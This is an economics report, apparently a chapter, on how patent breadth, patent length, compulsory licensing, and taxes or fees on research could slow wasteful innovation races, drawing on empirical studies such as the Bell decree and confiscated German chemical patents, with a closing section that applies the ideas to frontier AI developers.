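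Governments have more freedom over breadth than over length. The TRIPS agreement, a 1994 trade treaty, requires its members to grant patents lasting at least 20 years from filing. No treaty sets breadth in the same way. *On the Complex Economics of Patent Scope* (Merges and Nelson, 1990) points out that examiners and judges decide it case by case, with considerable discretion. In 1895, for example, the US Supreme Court rejected a claim to all fibrous and textile materials as lamp filaments. The patentees had shown only that carbonised paper worked, and Thomas Edison had needed long experiments to find a suitable bamboo.

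### Long and narrow, or short and broad

A short, broad patent and a long, narrow one can give the inventor the same W but harm buyers by different amounts. Gilbert and Shapiro (1990), in *Optimal Patent Length and Breadth*, set out conditions under which patents should last for ever, with breadth adjusted to provide the right reward. In their model, breadth is the price the owner may charge. A small markup loses only the buyers who value the product at barely more than it costs to make, but each further increase loses buyers who value it more. The first dollars of profit therefore do the least harm, so a small profit every year for ever does less harm than the same reward collected over a few years.

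The difference is large in the example, again with straight-line demand:

| | Winner's prize | Social value | Pace | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free racing, full patent for ever | 100 | 150 | 0.145 | 92 |
| Full breadth, seven years | 50 | 175 | 0.10 | 117 |
| Half the yearly profit, for ever | 50 | 196 | 0.10 | 133 |

Only about 6 million of each improvement comes from less racing. The rest comes from lower prices, which raise V. A higher V also justifies a faster pace. With the narrow patent, the efficient pace is about 0.11, which would require a W of about 60. But a larger prize raises prices again, and the net gain stays between 131 and 133 million for any W from 40 to 60.

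This result depends on treating a narrow patent as a price cap. In practice, judges decide which rival products infringe, and the price then depends on how buyers and competitors react.

*How Broad Should the Scope of Patent Protection Be?* (Klemperer, 1990) compares two ways that patents harm buyers. Under a narrow patent, some buyers settle for a cheaper version that they like less. Under a broad patent, the price is higher and some stop buying that kind of product altogether. The best combination of length and breadth depends on which loss is easier to avoid. Long, narrow patents are best if every buyer finds it equally inconvenient to switch versions, because the owner can price just low enough to keep them all. If instead every buyer would pay the same maximum price for the product, short, broad patents are best, because the owner can charge that price without losing anyone.

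Gallini (1992), in *Patent Policy and Costly Imitation*, points out that competitors can pay to invent around a patent, and are more likely to do so if it lasts longer. Suppose that inventing around the patent in the example costs 20 million. A patent of just under six years gives the inventor 45 million, because no rival could recover its 20 million in that time. With a seven-year patent, one rival enters and the inventor gets only about 22 million. With an endless patent, two rivals enter and the inventor gets 25 million, while the rivals together spend 40 million on substitutes for something that already exists. Gallini concludes that patents should be short enough to discourage imitation, and in her model they should also be broad.

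Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, explain the main objection, which is that the inventor could license the two rivals for just under 20 million each. Buyers would pay the same price as before, nobody would repeat the research, and the inventor would collect about 65 million instead of 25 million. This restores the case for long and narrow patents, but only if there is a threat of entry from many firms that the inventor can't identify. With a single known rival, the inventor would offer a licence with royalties high enough to keep the price at the monopoly level.

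Drug patents provide a test because American law lets a maker of generic drugs seek approval before a patent expires by certifying that the patent is invalid or that its own product doesn't infringe. *Optimal Patent Policy for Pharmaceutical Industry* (Izhak, Saxell and Takalo, 2020) uses two legal changes that altered the effective life of patents whose applications had spent more than three years under examination. The first shortened these patents by 17%, and early generic entry fell by 8–10 percentage points. The second lengthened them by 10%, and entry rose by 7 points. Broader claims reduced entry by about 2 points, but this estimate is weaker because it relies on differences between lenient and strict examiners, and applications aren't assigned to examiners entirely at random. Izhak and colleagues conclude that drug patents should be shorter and broader. They also found little sign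 that patent owners license generic makers in advance, so the objection about licensing seems to matter little in this industry. Their evidence concerns rivals who enter after the invention, not firms racing to make it.

Even when imitation costs nothing, it is a poor substitute for a price cap. With one imitator in the example, society loses 22 million while the inventor keeps 44 million, a loss of 50 cents per dollar of the inventor's profit. The ratio is the same under a monopoly or with two imitators. Shapiro's figure of 25 cents counted the profits of both sellers, because both had made the invention. An imitator's profit doesn't reward any invention, so if imitation costs anything, shortening the patent is better in this example.

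Denicolò (1996), in *Patent Races and Optimal Patent Breadth and Length*, studies how broad and how long patents should be when many firms race to invent. Roughly, the less efficient competition is once the product reaches the market, the more likely it is that patents should be short and broad. Meller (2023), in *Incentives in R&D markets*, shows formally that narrow patents that never expire are best if each increase in breadth does more harm than the last and adds less to the incentive to invent, while the broadest possible patents are best if each increase does less harm and adds more incentive.

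In the race model, firms respond only to W and L, so two patents that produce the same W and L lead to the same race. The mix of breadth and length affects the pace of the race only if breadth changes what the losers can sell.

Meller lists nine models of single inventions. Patents that never expire can be best in six of them, maximum breadth can be best in six, and three appear in both groups. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of breadth. A regulator therefore needs to know whether, in the particular market, the owner of a narrower patent would cut its price, license others, or face rivals who had spent money getting around the patent.

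IPdigIT reports a suggestion to grant broad patents in fields such as computing and telecommunications, where firms can choose among many ideas that don't compete, and narrower patents in other industries. This doesn't fit well with Thompson and Kuhn's records, in which computing and communications had the highest rates of near-simultaneous invention.

### When to grant the patent

Most of this theory assumes that the winner receives a patent when the work is finished, but firms often patent much earlier. A drug company, for example, can patent a compound before it has shown that the drug is safe or effective. *Optimal Rules for Patent Races* (Judd, Schmedders and Yeltekin, 2002) treats the timing as a choice. In its model, two firms work through five or ten stages of development, and each can see how far the other has got. A planner chooses the stage at which the patent is awarded, and the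 first firm to reach it gets the patent and finishes the work alone. The planner also chooses the prize, as a share of the invention's social value, but can't tell which firm has lower costs.

The table shows the best rules in one set of calculations, with five stages and decisions roughly once a month. The first column is the loss to society that each dollar of prize causes, through monopoly prices or the taxes needed to pay for the prize.

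| Loss per dollar of prize | Identical firms | One firm with twice the costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No race, prize 100% | No race, prize 100% |
| 0.10 | No race, prize 34% | Patent at stage 5, prize 20% |
| 0.25 | Patent at stage 5, prize 10% | Patent at stage 4, prize 16% |
| 0.40 | Patent at stage 5, prize 10% | Patent at stage 3, prize 12% |
| 1.00 | Patent at stage 5, prize 8% | Patent at stage 3, prize 10% |

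"No race" means that the planner picks a firm at random before anyone starts work. If rewards cost society nothing, the planner can give this firm the invention's full social value, and the firm then chooses the right effort without a rival. The formula from the first section gives the same answer, because with one firm there is no contest motive, and if W = V, the timing motive equals society's gain from speed. When rewards are expensive, a race for a smaller prize is a cheaper way to get firms to work hard. In the three-firm example, monopoly loses 50 cents per dollar, which is well inside the range where a race is best.

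Racing also helps select the better firm, because an inefficient one is unlikely to stay ahead by luck for long. Judd and colleagues conclude that a race is undesirable only if rewards cost society little, the firms have similar technology, and the planner counts the firms' profits and costs as well as the benefits to consumers. A planner who cares only about consumers always wants a race, with a smaller prize and a longer wait.

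An early patent shortens the race but concentrates effort before the grant. Judd and colleagues follow one simulated race in which the patent is granted at stage 3 of 5. The firm with higher costs gets a lucky start and raises its effort from 0.02 to 0.37, and its rival speeds up to keep up. Both reach stage 3 in the tenth period. The higher-cost firm wins the patent by coin toss, then cuts its effort sharply because it no longer has a competitor. The early stages get too much effort and the later ones too little, unless the prize for finishing is large.

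### Kitch's case for early, broad patents

In 1977, the law professor Edmund Kitch made a broader case for early patents by comparing them to mining claims. A prospector who finds ore gets the sole right to a plot of land and can develop it without worrying that someone else will dig there first. Similarly, an early and broad patent would let its owner plan the development of a whole field, license other firms to do parts of the work, and avoid duplication.

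In the example, the net gain depends heavily on licensing. An owner who could direct all three laboratories, with W still at 100, would run each at about 0.085, for a net gain of just under 98 million, almost the same as at the efficient pace. An owner who worked alone would run one laboratory at about 0.16, with an expected wait of 6.3 years and a net gain of only 80 million, compared with 92 million under free racing.

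Merges and Nelson doubt that owners can coordinate others in this way. In their own research, they found no case of a broad patent holder using individually tailored licences to direct other firms' research. Licences are expensive to negotiate, and a firm that is good at one part of a field tends to neglect the rest. Nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, so it helps to have many people trying. Gallini and Scotchmer mention James Watt, who refused to license improvements to his steam engine. When his patents expired in 1800, many delayed inventions followed. Merges and Nelson accept that rivalry wastes money, but they expect too little rivalry to do more harm than too much. They would narrow pioneers' claims at the margin without greatly reducing the reward for the first invention.

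Kitch's proposal can also move the race instead of ending it. In the example, the right to direct all three laboratories would be worth about 62 million, so firms would spend heavily to be the first to qualify. Gallini and Scotchmer describe a later model by Denicolò with one race for a basic invention and another for its successor. Giving more of the profit to the first inventor may only create a wasteful race in basic research and leave too little investment in the second stage. This danger is greatest in fields driven by new science, such as biotechnology, where Merges and Nelson expect many teams to see the same opportunity at once. Earlier filing has a partial benefit, because the patent term runs from filing and the patent therefore expires earlier too.

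The government could also avoid the early race by selling the right to the patent. Abramowicz's *The Uneasy Case for Patent Races over Auctions* considers auctions for patents covering whole fields of invention. The winner could be the bidder that commits the most money to research or promises the lowest price. In the example, an ordinary auction could raise up to 62 million for the government, which firms would otherwise be willing to spend on inventing first. The government would have to define the field before anyone had made the inventions in it, and Kitch considered this a reason to prefer patents.

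### What happens when courts remove a patent

The best-known evidence on weaker patents comes from Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman's *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (2015), which studied cases at the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. This court hears patent appeals and assigns judges at random. Some judges are more inclined than others to invalidate patents, so the assignment works somewhat like an experiment. After the court invalidated a patent, later patents cited it about 50% more often on average. The increase appeared in computers, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technologies. It came entirely from cases in which a large company lost a patent and small firms then built on the invention.

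However, Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams's *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019) found that, on average, patents on human genes had no important effect on later research or product development. They compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications, and also used differences in how readily examiners granted patents.

Together, the two studies suggest that broad patents block later work in some fields but not in others. Neither measures racing. The original inventors had done their research before the court or the examiner decided, so the studies can't show how hard firms would have worked if they had expected weaker patents.

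### How weaker patents fail

Secrecy limits how far a government can reduce the prize. If a firm could earn 60 million by keeping a manufacturing process secret, and the government lowers the value of a patent to 50 million, the firm will choose secrecy and W will stay at 60 million. Its rivals then can't learn from a published application, so they may repeat more of the work.

Very narrow patents also encourage near-copies. King Gillette's patent of 1904 covered a thin, detachable razor blade that needed a holder to keep it rigid. A competitor argued that the patent hadn't described the competitor's own design, but the court rejected the argument. Merges and Nelson warn that if patents covered only the exact versions their inventors had described, imitators would soon find minor variations that made the patents useless. Inventors could respond by patenting the variations themselves, which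 would add to the patent fences. If copying became cheap enough, the race would turn into the waiting game described earlier.

The largest loss occurs when nobody attempts an invention. Suppose each firm in the example must also spend 25 million to set up a laboratory. Two firms would enter for a prize of 100 million, and society would gain about 40 million after all costs. For a prize of 50 million, even a firm with no rivals would expect only about 21 million before the cost of the laboratory, so none would enter. The risk is serious because patent rules apply to many inventions at once, and the evidence on social returns suggests that most research deserves more encouragement. Gallini and Scotchmer recommend a separate system of protection for each group of inventions with similar needs, so that a rule designed for cheap inventions doesn't also apply to expensive ones.

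## Compulsory licensing

A government body usually has to approve a compulsory licence, and the patent owner is paid but doesn't have to consent, as the Congressional Research Service's *Compulsory Licensing of Patented Inventions* explains. The winner of a race keeps its patent and collects royalties. The losers can sell the product and keep any profit left after paying royalties, and buyers pay less because more firms compete.

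Cutting patent breadth can have similar effects, but their size depends on how judges interpret the patent. With a compulsory licence, a regulator sets the price, which determines both W and L.

In the three-firm example, the firms run at the efficient pace of 0.10 when 0.3W − 0.2L = 15, where W is the winner's prize and L is the payment to each runner-up, both in millions. A prize of 60 million and runner-up payments of 15 million each meet this condition. Of the 100 million that a monopolist would earn, the winner gets 60 million, the two runners-up get 30 million in total as licensees, and buyers get the other 10 million.

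### What the royalty does

Suppose again that demand follows a straight line and each firm decides how much to produce. Let s be the royalty per unit, as a share of the markup that a monopolist would charge. If only the two losers can get licences, then

L = 25(1 − s)² and W = 100 − 75(1 − s)²

An extra million for each loser therefore costs the winner three million. The table shows what different royalties do to the race.

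| Royalty (share of monopoly markup) | Winner's prize | Runner-up payment | Pace | Expected wait (years) | Research spending | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 25 | 0.046 | 7.2 | 3 | 106 |
| 25% | 58 | 14 | 0.098 | 3.4 | 14 | 121 |
| 50% | 81 | 6 | 0.126 | 2.6 | 22 | 114 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 0.145 | 2.3 | 30 | 92 |

A royalty of 100% leaves licensees unable to sell at a profit, so the licence changes nothing. With no royalty, the winner earns no more than the losers, so firms have no incentive to win the race, and the invention takes more than seven years to arrive. Society is still better off than under free racing, but only because three sellers keep the price down once the product exists.

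The best royalty in this model is between a fifth and a quarter of the monopoly markup. Less racing accounts for about 6 million of the improvement, and lower prices for the rest. Each firm expects about 17 million, the same as under free racing, but would expect about 8 million if the government halved the prize instead.

The result changes a good deal if anyone can get a licence, including firms that did no research. Competition then pushes the price down to the cost of production plus the royalty, and licensees earn almost nothing. L falls to zero and W consists of the royalties. If the royalty is zero, W is also zero and no firm starts the research.

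Pankaj Tandon studied licences of this open kind in *Optimal Patents with Compulsory Licensing* (1982), with the government setting both the royalty and the patent's length. He found that the patent should last forever and carry a low royalty. The reasoning resembles Gilbert and Shapiro's later case for long, narrow patents. Tandon wanted to reward inventors at the least cost to buyers, not to slow a race, but his answer also works for the race in the example. An endless patent with a royalty of 29% of the monopoly markup gives a W of 50 million and a net gain of about 133 million, the same net gain as an endless patent narrowed to half its yearly profit.

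A limited patent term makes little difference here. A 20-year patent would provide the same W if the royalty rose to about 35% of the monopoly markup, and the net gain would fall by only about 1 million. The royalty matters much more than the patent's length, which is helpful because trade rules already require a term of at least 20 years.

### Setting the rate before the invention exists

Firms will slow down only if they know roughly what the royalty will be at the time they choose their pace, but nobody knows then what the invention will be worth.

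If a regulator sets a royalty in dollars at a quarter of the expected monopoly markup, and buyers turn out to be willing to pay twice as much as expected, the royalty is only an eighth of the actual monopoly markup. The winner then earns about 85 million instead of the 116 million it would have earned at the intended share. A fixed royalty therefore gives the inventor a smaller share when the invention is more valuable, even though races for more valuable inventions are the most likely to be too slow already.

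A royalty set as a percentage of sales rises with the price but does not depend on costs. A 5% royalty takes half the profit from a product with a 10% margin but hardly matters for software that costs almost nothing to copy. Past rates were low. Bell, the American telephone monopoly, charged between 1% and 6% of the net sales price before the government intervened. When Xerox settled an antitrust case in 1975, it had to license its whole portfolio of copier patents. A licensee paid nothing for the first three patents, 0.5% for each of the next three and nothing for the rest, so the total could not exceed 1.5% (Scherer and Watal, 2014, *Competition Policy and Intellectual Property*).

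The regulator could wait until the invention is on sale, when its value is easier to judge, but by then the inventor has already spent the research money, so a very low royalty seems to help buyers without deterring the research. Firms that expect the regulator to think this way will assume a low W from the start. A formula announced in advance and difficult to change would protect them from this.

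International law makes such a promise harder to make. The TRIPS agreement generally allows a compulsory licence only after negotiations for a voluntary one have failed, with exceptions for emergencies and for remedies against anti-competitive conduct. A firm in a race therefore can't be sure of getting a licence if it loses, so the prospect of one does less to narrow the prize gap than a guaranteed one would.

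### Licences that inventors could not foresee

The best natural experiment of compulsory licensing began during the First World War. In October 1917, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let American firms use enemy-owned patents for the war effort. Congress later allowed the government to confiscate these patents. From 1919, the Chemical Foundation licensed them to American firms, usually below the market rate.

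*Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) studied 727 of the licensed patents, all in chemistry. It divided organic chemistry into 7,248 narrow fields, 336 of which had at least one licensed patent, and compared how many patents American inventors received in each field before and after the war. Patenting rose by 20–25% more in the fields with licensed patents than in the others. French inventors, who couldn't get these licences, showed no such increase, which makes it less likely that the fields were simply becoming more popular.

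The full effect took eight or nine years to appear. Patents didn't contain everything that American firms needed to know. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia failed to make a German gout drug from the confiscated patent. Part of the later increase came from experience. At Du Pont, patents that the company had licensed itself increased its inventing about four times as much as patents licensed by other firms.

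*Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015) uses 79,591 German chemical patents with application dates from 1900 to 1930 to compare fields in which American firms had taken licences with fields in which they hadn't. After 1918, German inventors applied for about three more patents a year in the licensed fields, an increase of 28%. Some of these patents were probably defensive or of little value, but the increase was still 17% among patents whose owners paid the expensive fees to renew them for at least five years. The published version, *Compulsory licensing and innovation* (2017), reports a 30% increase for German firms whose own inventions the Americans had licensed.

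The increase in patenting was largest in fields that had little competition before the war. This fits the idea that monopolists work harder when threatened, although patenting may already have been growing slightly faster in the licensed fields before 1918.

Neither study shows that compulsory licensing reduces racing. Congress acted after the inventions existed, so the licences can't have changed how hard anyone worked to make them. Moser and Voena measured later invention by the licensees, and Baten and colleagues measured it by the owners. The German result has some bearing on incentives, because after 1918 German firms knew that a foreign government could take their patents. If this discouraged them, other effects outweighed it. But they had lost only their American patents and kept their protection at home, so their experience is a weak test of how a licence that applied everywhere would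 affect incentives.

### The Bell decree

In January 1956, Bell settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license 7,820 existing patents without royalties. They made up 1.3% of American patents then in force. Bell had to license its later patents too, but could charge a reasonable royalty.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, matched Bell's older patents with others that had the same year, technical class and number of citations. Other companies' citations to the Bell patents rose by 17% between 1955 and 1960. The increase was 32% among small, young firms and individual inventors, and about 6% among the rest. Three large companies that were exempt from the decree because they already had access to Bell's patents didn't start citing them more.

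Telecommunications equipment showed no such increase, even though it was the industry the government had wanted to open. Bell's operating companies bought their equipment from Bell's own manufacturer and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A rival could use the patents but had almost nobody to sell to. In the race model, a licence does nothing for L if the winner also controls access to customers. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the study, finds that the increase in innovation outside telecommunications was lasting.

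Bell knew about the licence somewhat earlier than the public did. It had suggested compulsory licensing as a settlement in May 1954, though at reasonable royalties, and citations began to rise in 1955. But more than 82% of the affected patents were applied for before 1949, the year the government sued. The free licence came too late to influence the research behind them, and the 17% again measures follow-on invention.

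The duty to license future patents is more informative, because Bell could take it into account when planning its research. Its parent company's research spending stayed at about 0.5% of operating revenue from 1949 to 1960, and Bell moved its work towards telecommunications, the only business the decree allowed. This is weak evidence about racing, though, because Bell was a regulated monopoly with a controlled rate of return, so it had little reason to cut research and few domestic rivals to race against.

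### Firms that expected to license

By early 1959, American antitrust cases had produced more than 100 licensing decrees, covering an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 patents. Many companies therefore had to decide how much research to do knowing they would have to share the results.

*The Political Economy of Patent Policy Reform in the United States* (Scherer, 2007) describes a project that Scherer and eight fellow students carried out at Harvard Business School in the 1950s. They interviewed 22 companies, many of them under compulsory licensing decrees, and received completed questionnaires from 69 companies that held 45,500 patents. They found that the decrees had done little or no harm to research. In 1977, Scherer found that companies under decrees spent more of their revenue on research than companies of similar size in the same fields.

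This is the best available evidence on licences that firms could foresee, and it shows no sign that they slowed their research. It has two weaknesses. A company's ratio of research to sales rises when it loses sales to new competitors, even if its research stays the same. The companies were also mostly established market leaders, rather than equals racing to invent something new.

The companies' own explanation was that patents weren't their main source of profit. They relied on a head start, efficient production and an existing sales network. Scherer cites a 1994 survey of more than a thousand laboratory managers, who said that being early was effective in protecting 53% of their product innovations, compared with 35% for patents. If being early accounts for most of the gap between the rewards for winning and losing, compulsory patent licensing leaves most of that gap in place, and companies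 keep racing.

Drugs are different, because a rival can copy a tested molecule for a tiny fraction of what the tests cost. Scherer and Watal report a British survey that asked companies how they would respond if every patent in the world were open to licensing at a reasonable royalty. On average, companies expected to cut research by 8%, but drug companies expected to cut it by 64%. In the three-firm example, a royalty of a quarter of the monopoly markup cuts research spending by a little over half, which is closer to the drug companies' answer than to the average. However, the companies were predicting their response to a hypothetical rule, and drug companies had an interest in giving a high number.

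There is little evidence from actual drug licences. In *Compulsory Licensing*, Friedman describes a talk about six licences imposed on American drug companies, usually as a condition of a merger. According to the talk, only one seemed to be followed by a visible fall in patent applications, but Friedman objects that six noisy cases can't support a conclusion either way. Scherer mentions a dissertation by Ziv Preis on merger settlements between 1980 and 1999. In some of its analyses, the decrees with the largest impact reduced research relative to sales for a few years, after which it usually recovered. However, Preis didn't separate the effect of the licence from that of the merger.

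Compulsory licensing can even start a new race. After Xerox had to license its patents, Japanese manufacturers entered the American market, and Xerox worked harder to improve its copiers. A later chief executive recalled that Xerox had lost touch with its customers and had inadequate products while it held a monopoly. Buyers gained from the competition, but the licence would have failed as a way to reduce research spending.

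### Secrecy and fights over the rate

Firms can avoid a duty to license by not patenting. Scherer's group found that companies under compulsory licensing decrees patented less, particularly when the invention was a manufacturing process they could keep secret. Bell appears to have delayed some applications at the patent office so that the patents would be granted after the cut-off date for free licences.

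Secrecy does the most damage when it hides a discovery that would help everyone finish sooner. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) model two firms racing to develop a product, either of which might discover a faster method. A firm that finds the method can patent it and offer its rival a licence, or keep it secret. A patent alerts the rival to the discovery, and the rival may then stop looking for the method and put all its effort into finishing with the old one. This makes the rival a stronger competitor and reduces what it will pay for a licence. Firms therefore hide the method if the prize is very large and prior user rights are strong.

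Licensing is voluntary in this model, but its formulas can be used to estimate the possible effect of a compulsory licence. Suppose the prize is 100 million, each firm spends 5 million a year, and the yearly success rate is 10% with the old method and 30% with the new one. A firm that patents the new method can charge its rival up to 29 million for a licence and expects 71 million in total. If it hides the method, it expects about 64 million, assuming that it can always go on using the method and that the rival keeps searching for it, with a 25% chance of finding it each year. The firm therefore does better by patenting, but if a regulator capped the licence fee below about 23 million, it would do better by hiding the method.

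Compulsory licensing of the finished product, by contrast, narrows the gap between the winner's and the loser's rewards, so a firm has less to gain from keeping its rival slow. A regulator who wants to reduce racing without encouraging secrecy should therefore require licensing of the final product and let firms bargain over the steps that lead to it.

In the example, raising the royalty from 25% to 50% of the monopoly markup gives the winner another 23 million and costs each licensee about 8 million. Both sides can therefore justify spending millions on lawyers and expert witnesses to fight over the rate, and this spending is as wasteful as spending on racing.

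Licence terms other than the basic royalty rate matter too. Du Pont licensed its cellophane patents to one American competitor, Sylvania, at a royalty of 2%, which rose to 30% if Sylvania's market share exceeded roughly 25%. Du Pont set these terms voluntarily, but a compulsory licence that controlled only the basic rate would still let a patent holder penalise a competitor for growing in similar ways.

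### What the duty would mean for AI

An AI developer's lead over its rivals comes less from patents than from its data, computing power, staff knowledge and model weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone with a copy can use to run the model). A licence limited to patents would do little to narrow the prize gap, so a regulator would have to decide what else the winner must share.

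Weights are the closest equivalent to an invention, because many firms can use them at once. A regulator could order the winner to hand over a copy or to sell access to the model at a set price. A copy raises L more, since the rival can study and improve the model as well as sell its services. But nobody can reliably take a copy back, each copy is another opportunity for theft, and a rival could remove the safeguards. Selling access avoids most of these problems, but the rival then depends on the winner for every improvement. Publishing the weights is the extreme case, equivalent to licensing them to everyone at a royalty of zero.

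Rivals can use the same data at the same time, subject to privacy and copyright, just as they can use the same invention. But a chip that one firm is using isn't available to another, so a duty to share computing power takes capacity away from the winner. If the price rivals pay for access is too low to cover the cost of building data centres, firms will build fewer of them.

American chemists needed years to use German patents effectively, and a rival might similarly struggle with a licensed model whose training methods it doesn't understand. If developers had to license only the models they already sell, they would also have a reason to keep their best ones for internal use, much as Bell held back its patents. That could be worse than ordinary secrecy if the hidden model speeds up the winner's own research.

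The access mandates that governments adopted or proposed in 2025 and early 2026 mostly concern data. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share parts of its search index and user-interaction data with qualified competitors, after ruling that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings on how Google must share search data under the Digital Markets Act, including whether AI chatbot providers are eligible. The act requires fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, which again raises the problem of setting a rate. These measures may help rivals build competing products but don't give them the winner's model.

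In December 2025, a committee set up by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a compulsory licence that would let AI developers train on copyrighted works without permission, in return for royalties at rates set by a government-appointed body. This would make training data easier to obtain for every developer, including new ones, but would not change the gap between the winner's and losers' payoffs. In the race model, making entry cheaper without changing that gap brings in more firms and raises total spending on speed.

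## Taxes and fees on research

A government can also slow a race by taxing it. A tax on research spending makes speed more expensive, which raises k in the race model. A tax on the reward makes winning less profitable, which lowers W.

The efficient pace in the three-firm example is 0.10. At that pace, the firm's marginal gain is (10 + 20)/0.16 = 187.5. Society's is 15/0.16 = 93.75, and so is the marginal cost. A firm will therefore stop at 0.10 only if its costs double or its gains halve. A tax at rate t on research spending multiplies the firm's costs by 1 + t, so the right rate is

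t = [rW + (n − 1)a(W − L)] / rV − 1 = 30/15 − 1 = 100%

A tax at rate τ on the prize multiplies the gains by 1 − τ when losers earn nothing, so the right rate is

τ = 1 − rV / [rW + (n − 1)aW] = 1 − 15/30 = 50%

In both formulas, a is the efficient pace. The table compares these taxes with two others that work less well. Amounts are present values in millions.

| | Pace | Research spending | Profit of each firm | Tax revenue | Net gain to society |
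|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free racing | 0.145 | 30 | 17 | 0 | 92 |
| 100% tax on research | 0.10 | 14 | 16 | 14 | 98 |
| 50% tax on the prize | 0.10 | 14 | 8 | 38 | 98 |
| 50% tax on profit, all costs deductible | 0.145 | 30 | 9 | 26 | 92 |
| Entry fee of 20 (one firm leaves) | 0.16 | 24 | 6 | 40 | 90 |

The research tax and the prize tax slow the race equally, but the research tax leaves each firm twice as much profit, so fewer firms will give up on the invention. However, firms must pay the research tax before anyone has won, which is hard on a start-up with little cash. Neither tax lowers the price buyers pay, so society gains less than it would from a narrower patent.

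A tax on profit doesn't change the pace of the race if firms can deduct all their research costs immediately. At a 50% rate, the firm keeps half of every gain, but the government also bears half of every cost. The firm's expected profit becomes (1 − τ)(gains − costs), where τ is the tax rate, so the same pace of research maximises profit with or without the tax. The government collects 26 million, and the three firms waste as much as before.

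This result holds only if losers can also use the deduction. A large company can deduct the cost of a failed project from its other profits, but a start-up with no income can't. If only the winner can use the deduction, the 50% tax slows the firms to about 0.11, three quarters of the way to the efficient pace.

A flat entry fee fails for a different reason. A fee below 17 million only raises money, because a firm that has paid it faces the same choice of pace as before. A fee of 20 million drives out one of the three firms, but the other two speed up, and society ends up slightly worse off than with no fee.

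### The right rate differs from race to race

The 100% rate is right for only one set of numbers. The next table changes one number at a time and leaves the rest of the example as it was.

| | Efficient pace | Right tax on research |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.10 | 100% |
| Each runner-up earns 50 | 0.10 | 33% |
| Five firms | 0.07 | about 160% |
| Invention worth 390 to society | 0.145 | 0% |
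| Invention worth 600 to society | 0.17 | subsidy of about 27% |

A general tax would also fall on research that is already too scarce. Lucking and colleagues estimated that the social returns to research are four times the private returns, and at that ratio the formula gives a subsidy of three quarters of the cost.

With AI, another unknown is how dangerous the technology is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers who share the risk of a catastrophe. They race partly to beat each other and partly because each bears only some of the danger it creates. The first motive accounts on average for 65% of the extra risk compared with a common pace if full-speed racing has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and for 44% if that chance is 25%. These results come from assumed numbers, not measurements, but they show that a government would need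 to know how great the danger is before it could set the tax.

### Crowding into the best prospects

Even if the total amount of research is right, firms may choose the wrong projects. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) explains this with two researchers and two problems. Suppose the problems are worth 150 million and 100 million. One researcher working alone has a 50% chance of solving either, and two working on the same problem have a 75% chance. If they split up, the expected value is 75 + 50 = 125 million. If both work on the larger problem, it falls to 112.5 million. Both will still choose the larger problem, because each can expect half of that 112.5 million, about 56 million, but only 50 million from the smaller problem.

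A tax on all prizes would leave them competing for the same one, since it reduces 56 and 50 in the same proportion. A tax of just over 11% on the larger prize alone would persuade one of them to switch. Levies on patent profits could partly fund the subsidies that Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest for less profitable or less feasible lines of research.

They find that timing makes the crowding much more costly. When one researcher solves a popular problem, all the others working on it must pay to move to something else. Firms also tackle the best problems too soon. A good unsolved problem is valuable to society because someone can still solve it later, but no firm owns it, so none has a reason to wait.

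Their model holds the total number of researchers fixed, so too many in one field means too few in others. Under that assumption, a general tax on research would mostly reduce researchers' pay and leave the pace of research unchanged. In practice, higher pay attracts some people into research, but training them takes years, so a general tax may slow a race less in the short run than the example suggests.

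A targeted tax requires better information than a general one because the government would have to identify the crowded fields before the inventions exist. Those fields may be popular partly because their inventions would benefit everyone. Hopenhayn and Squintani set this difficulty aside by assuming that inventors in every field collect the same share of what their inventions are worth.

### High patent fees

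A patent fee is a tax on the reward for inventing, and it takes a larger share of a small invention's value than of a large one's. *Research Races* (Llambias and Murphy, 2026) studies how this affects which projects firms choose. In its model, two firms can work on small improvements, which need one breakthrough, or compete for a radical invention, which needs two in sequence. Bringing either to market has a fixed cost, which covers patent fees, safety trials and marketing. If that cost is 0.4, it takes 80% of the value of an improvement worth 0.5 but only 20% of the value of a radical invention worth 2.

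In this model, higher fees reduce effort on whatever project a firm has chosen, and they make the radical invention more attractive compared with small improvements. They also discourage a firm from patenting the first breakthrough separately, because it would have to pay again for the second. Patenting early shows the rival how to do the first stage, and if the second stage is worth less than a small improvement, both firms abandon the project.

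Llambias and Murphy look for the fee that gets the radical invention finished soonest, so they don't ask whether the race is already too fast. The best fee is zero when the second stage is valuable enough that firms will finish anyway, but it can be positive when the second stage is worth little. Research subsidies also push firms towards radical inventions, but they cost the government money and speed up the race, while fees raise money and slow it down.

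Current patent fees are far too low to have these effects on a large invention. In 2025, a large company paid less than $20,000 in official fees to obtain an American patent and keep it for the full term. Halving the prize in the three-firm example would require a fee of 50 million. The cost of safety trials is closer to that amount. Llambias and Murphy cite a median of about $19 million for the main trials of a new drug.

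### Governments mostly subsidise research

Current policy encourages business research rather than discouraging it. Tax incentives and direct subsidies for this research average about 0.2% of GDP across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and reach about 0.4% in France, Portugal and Iceland.

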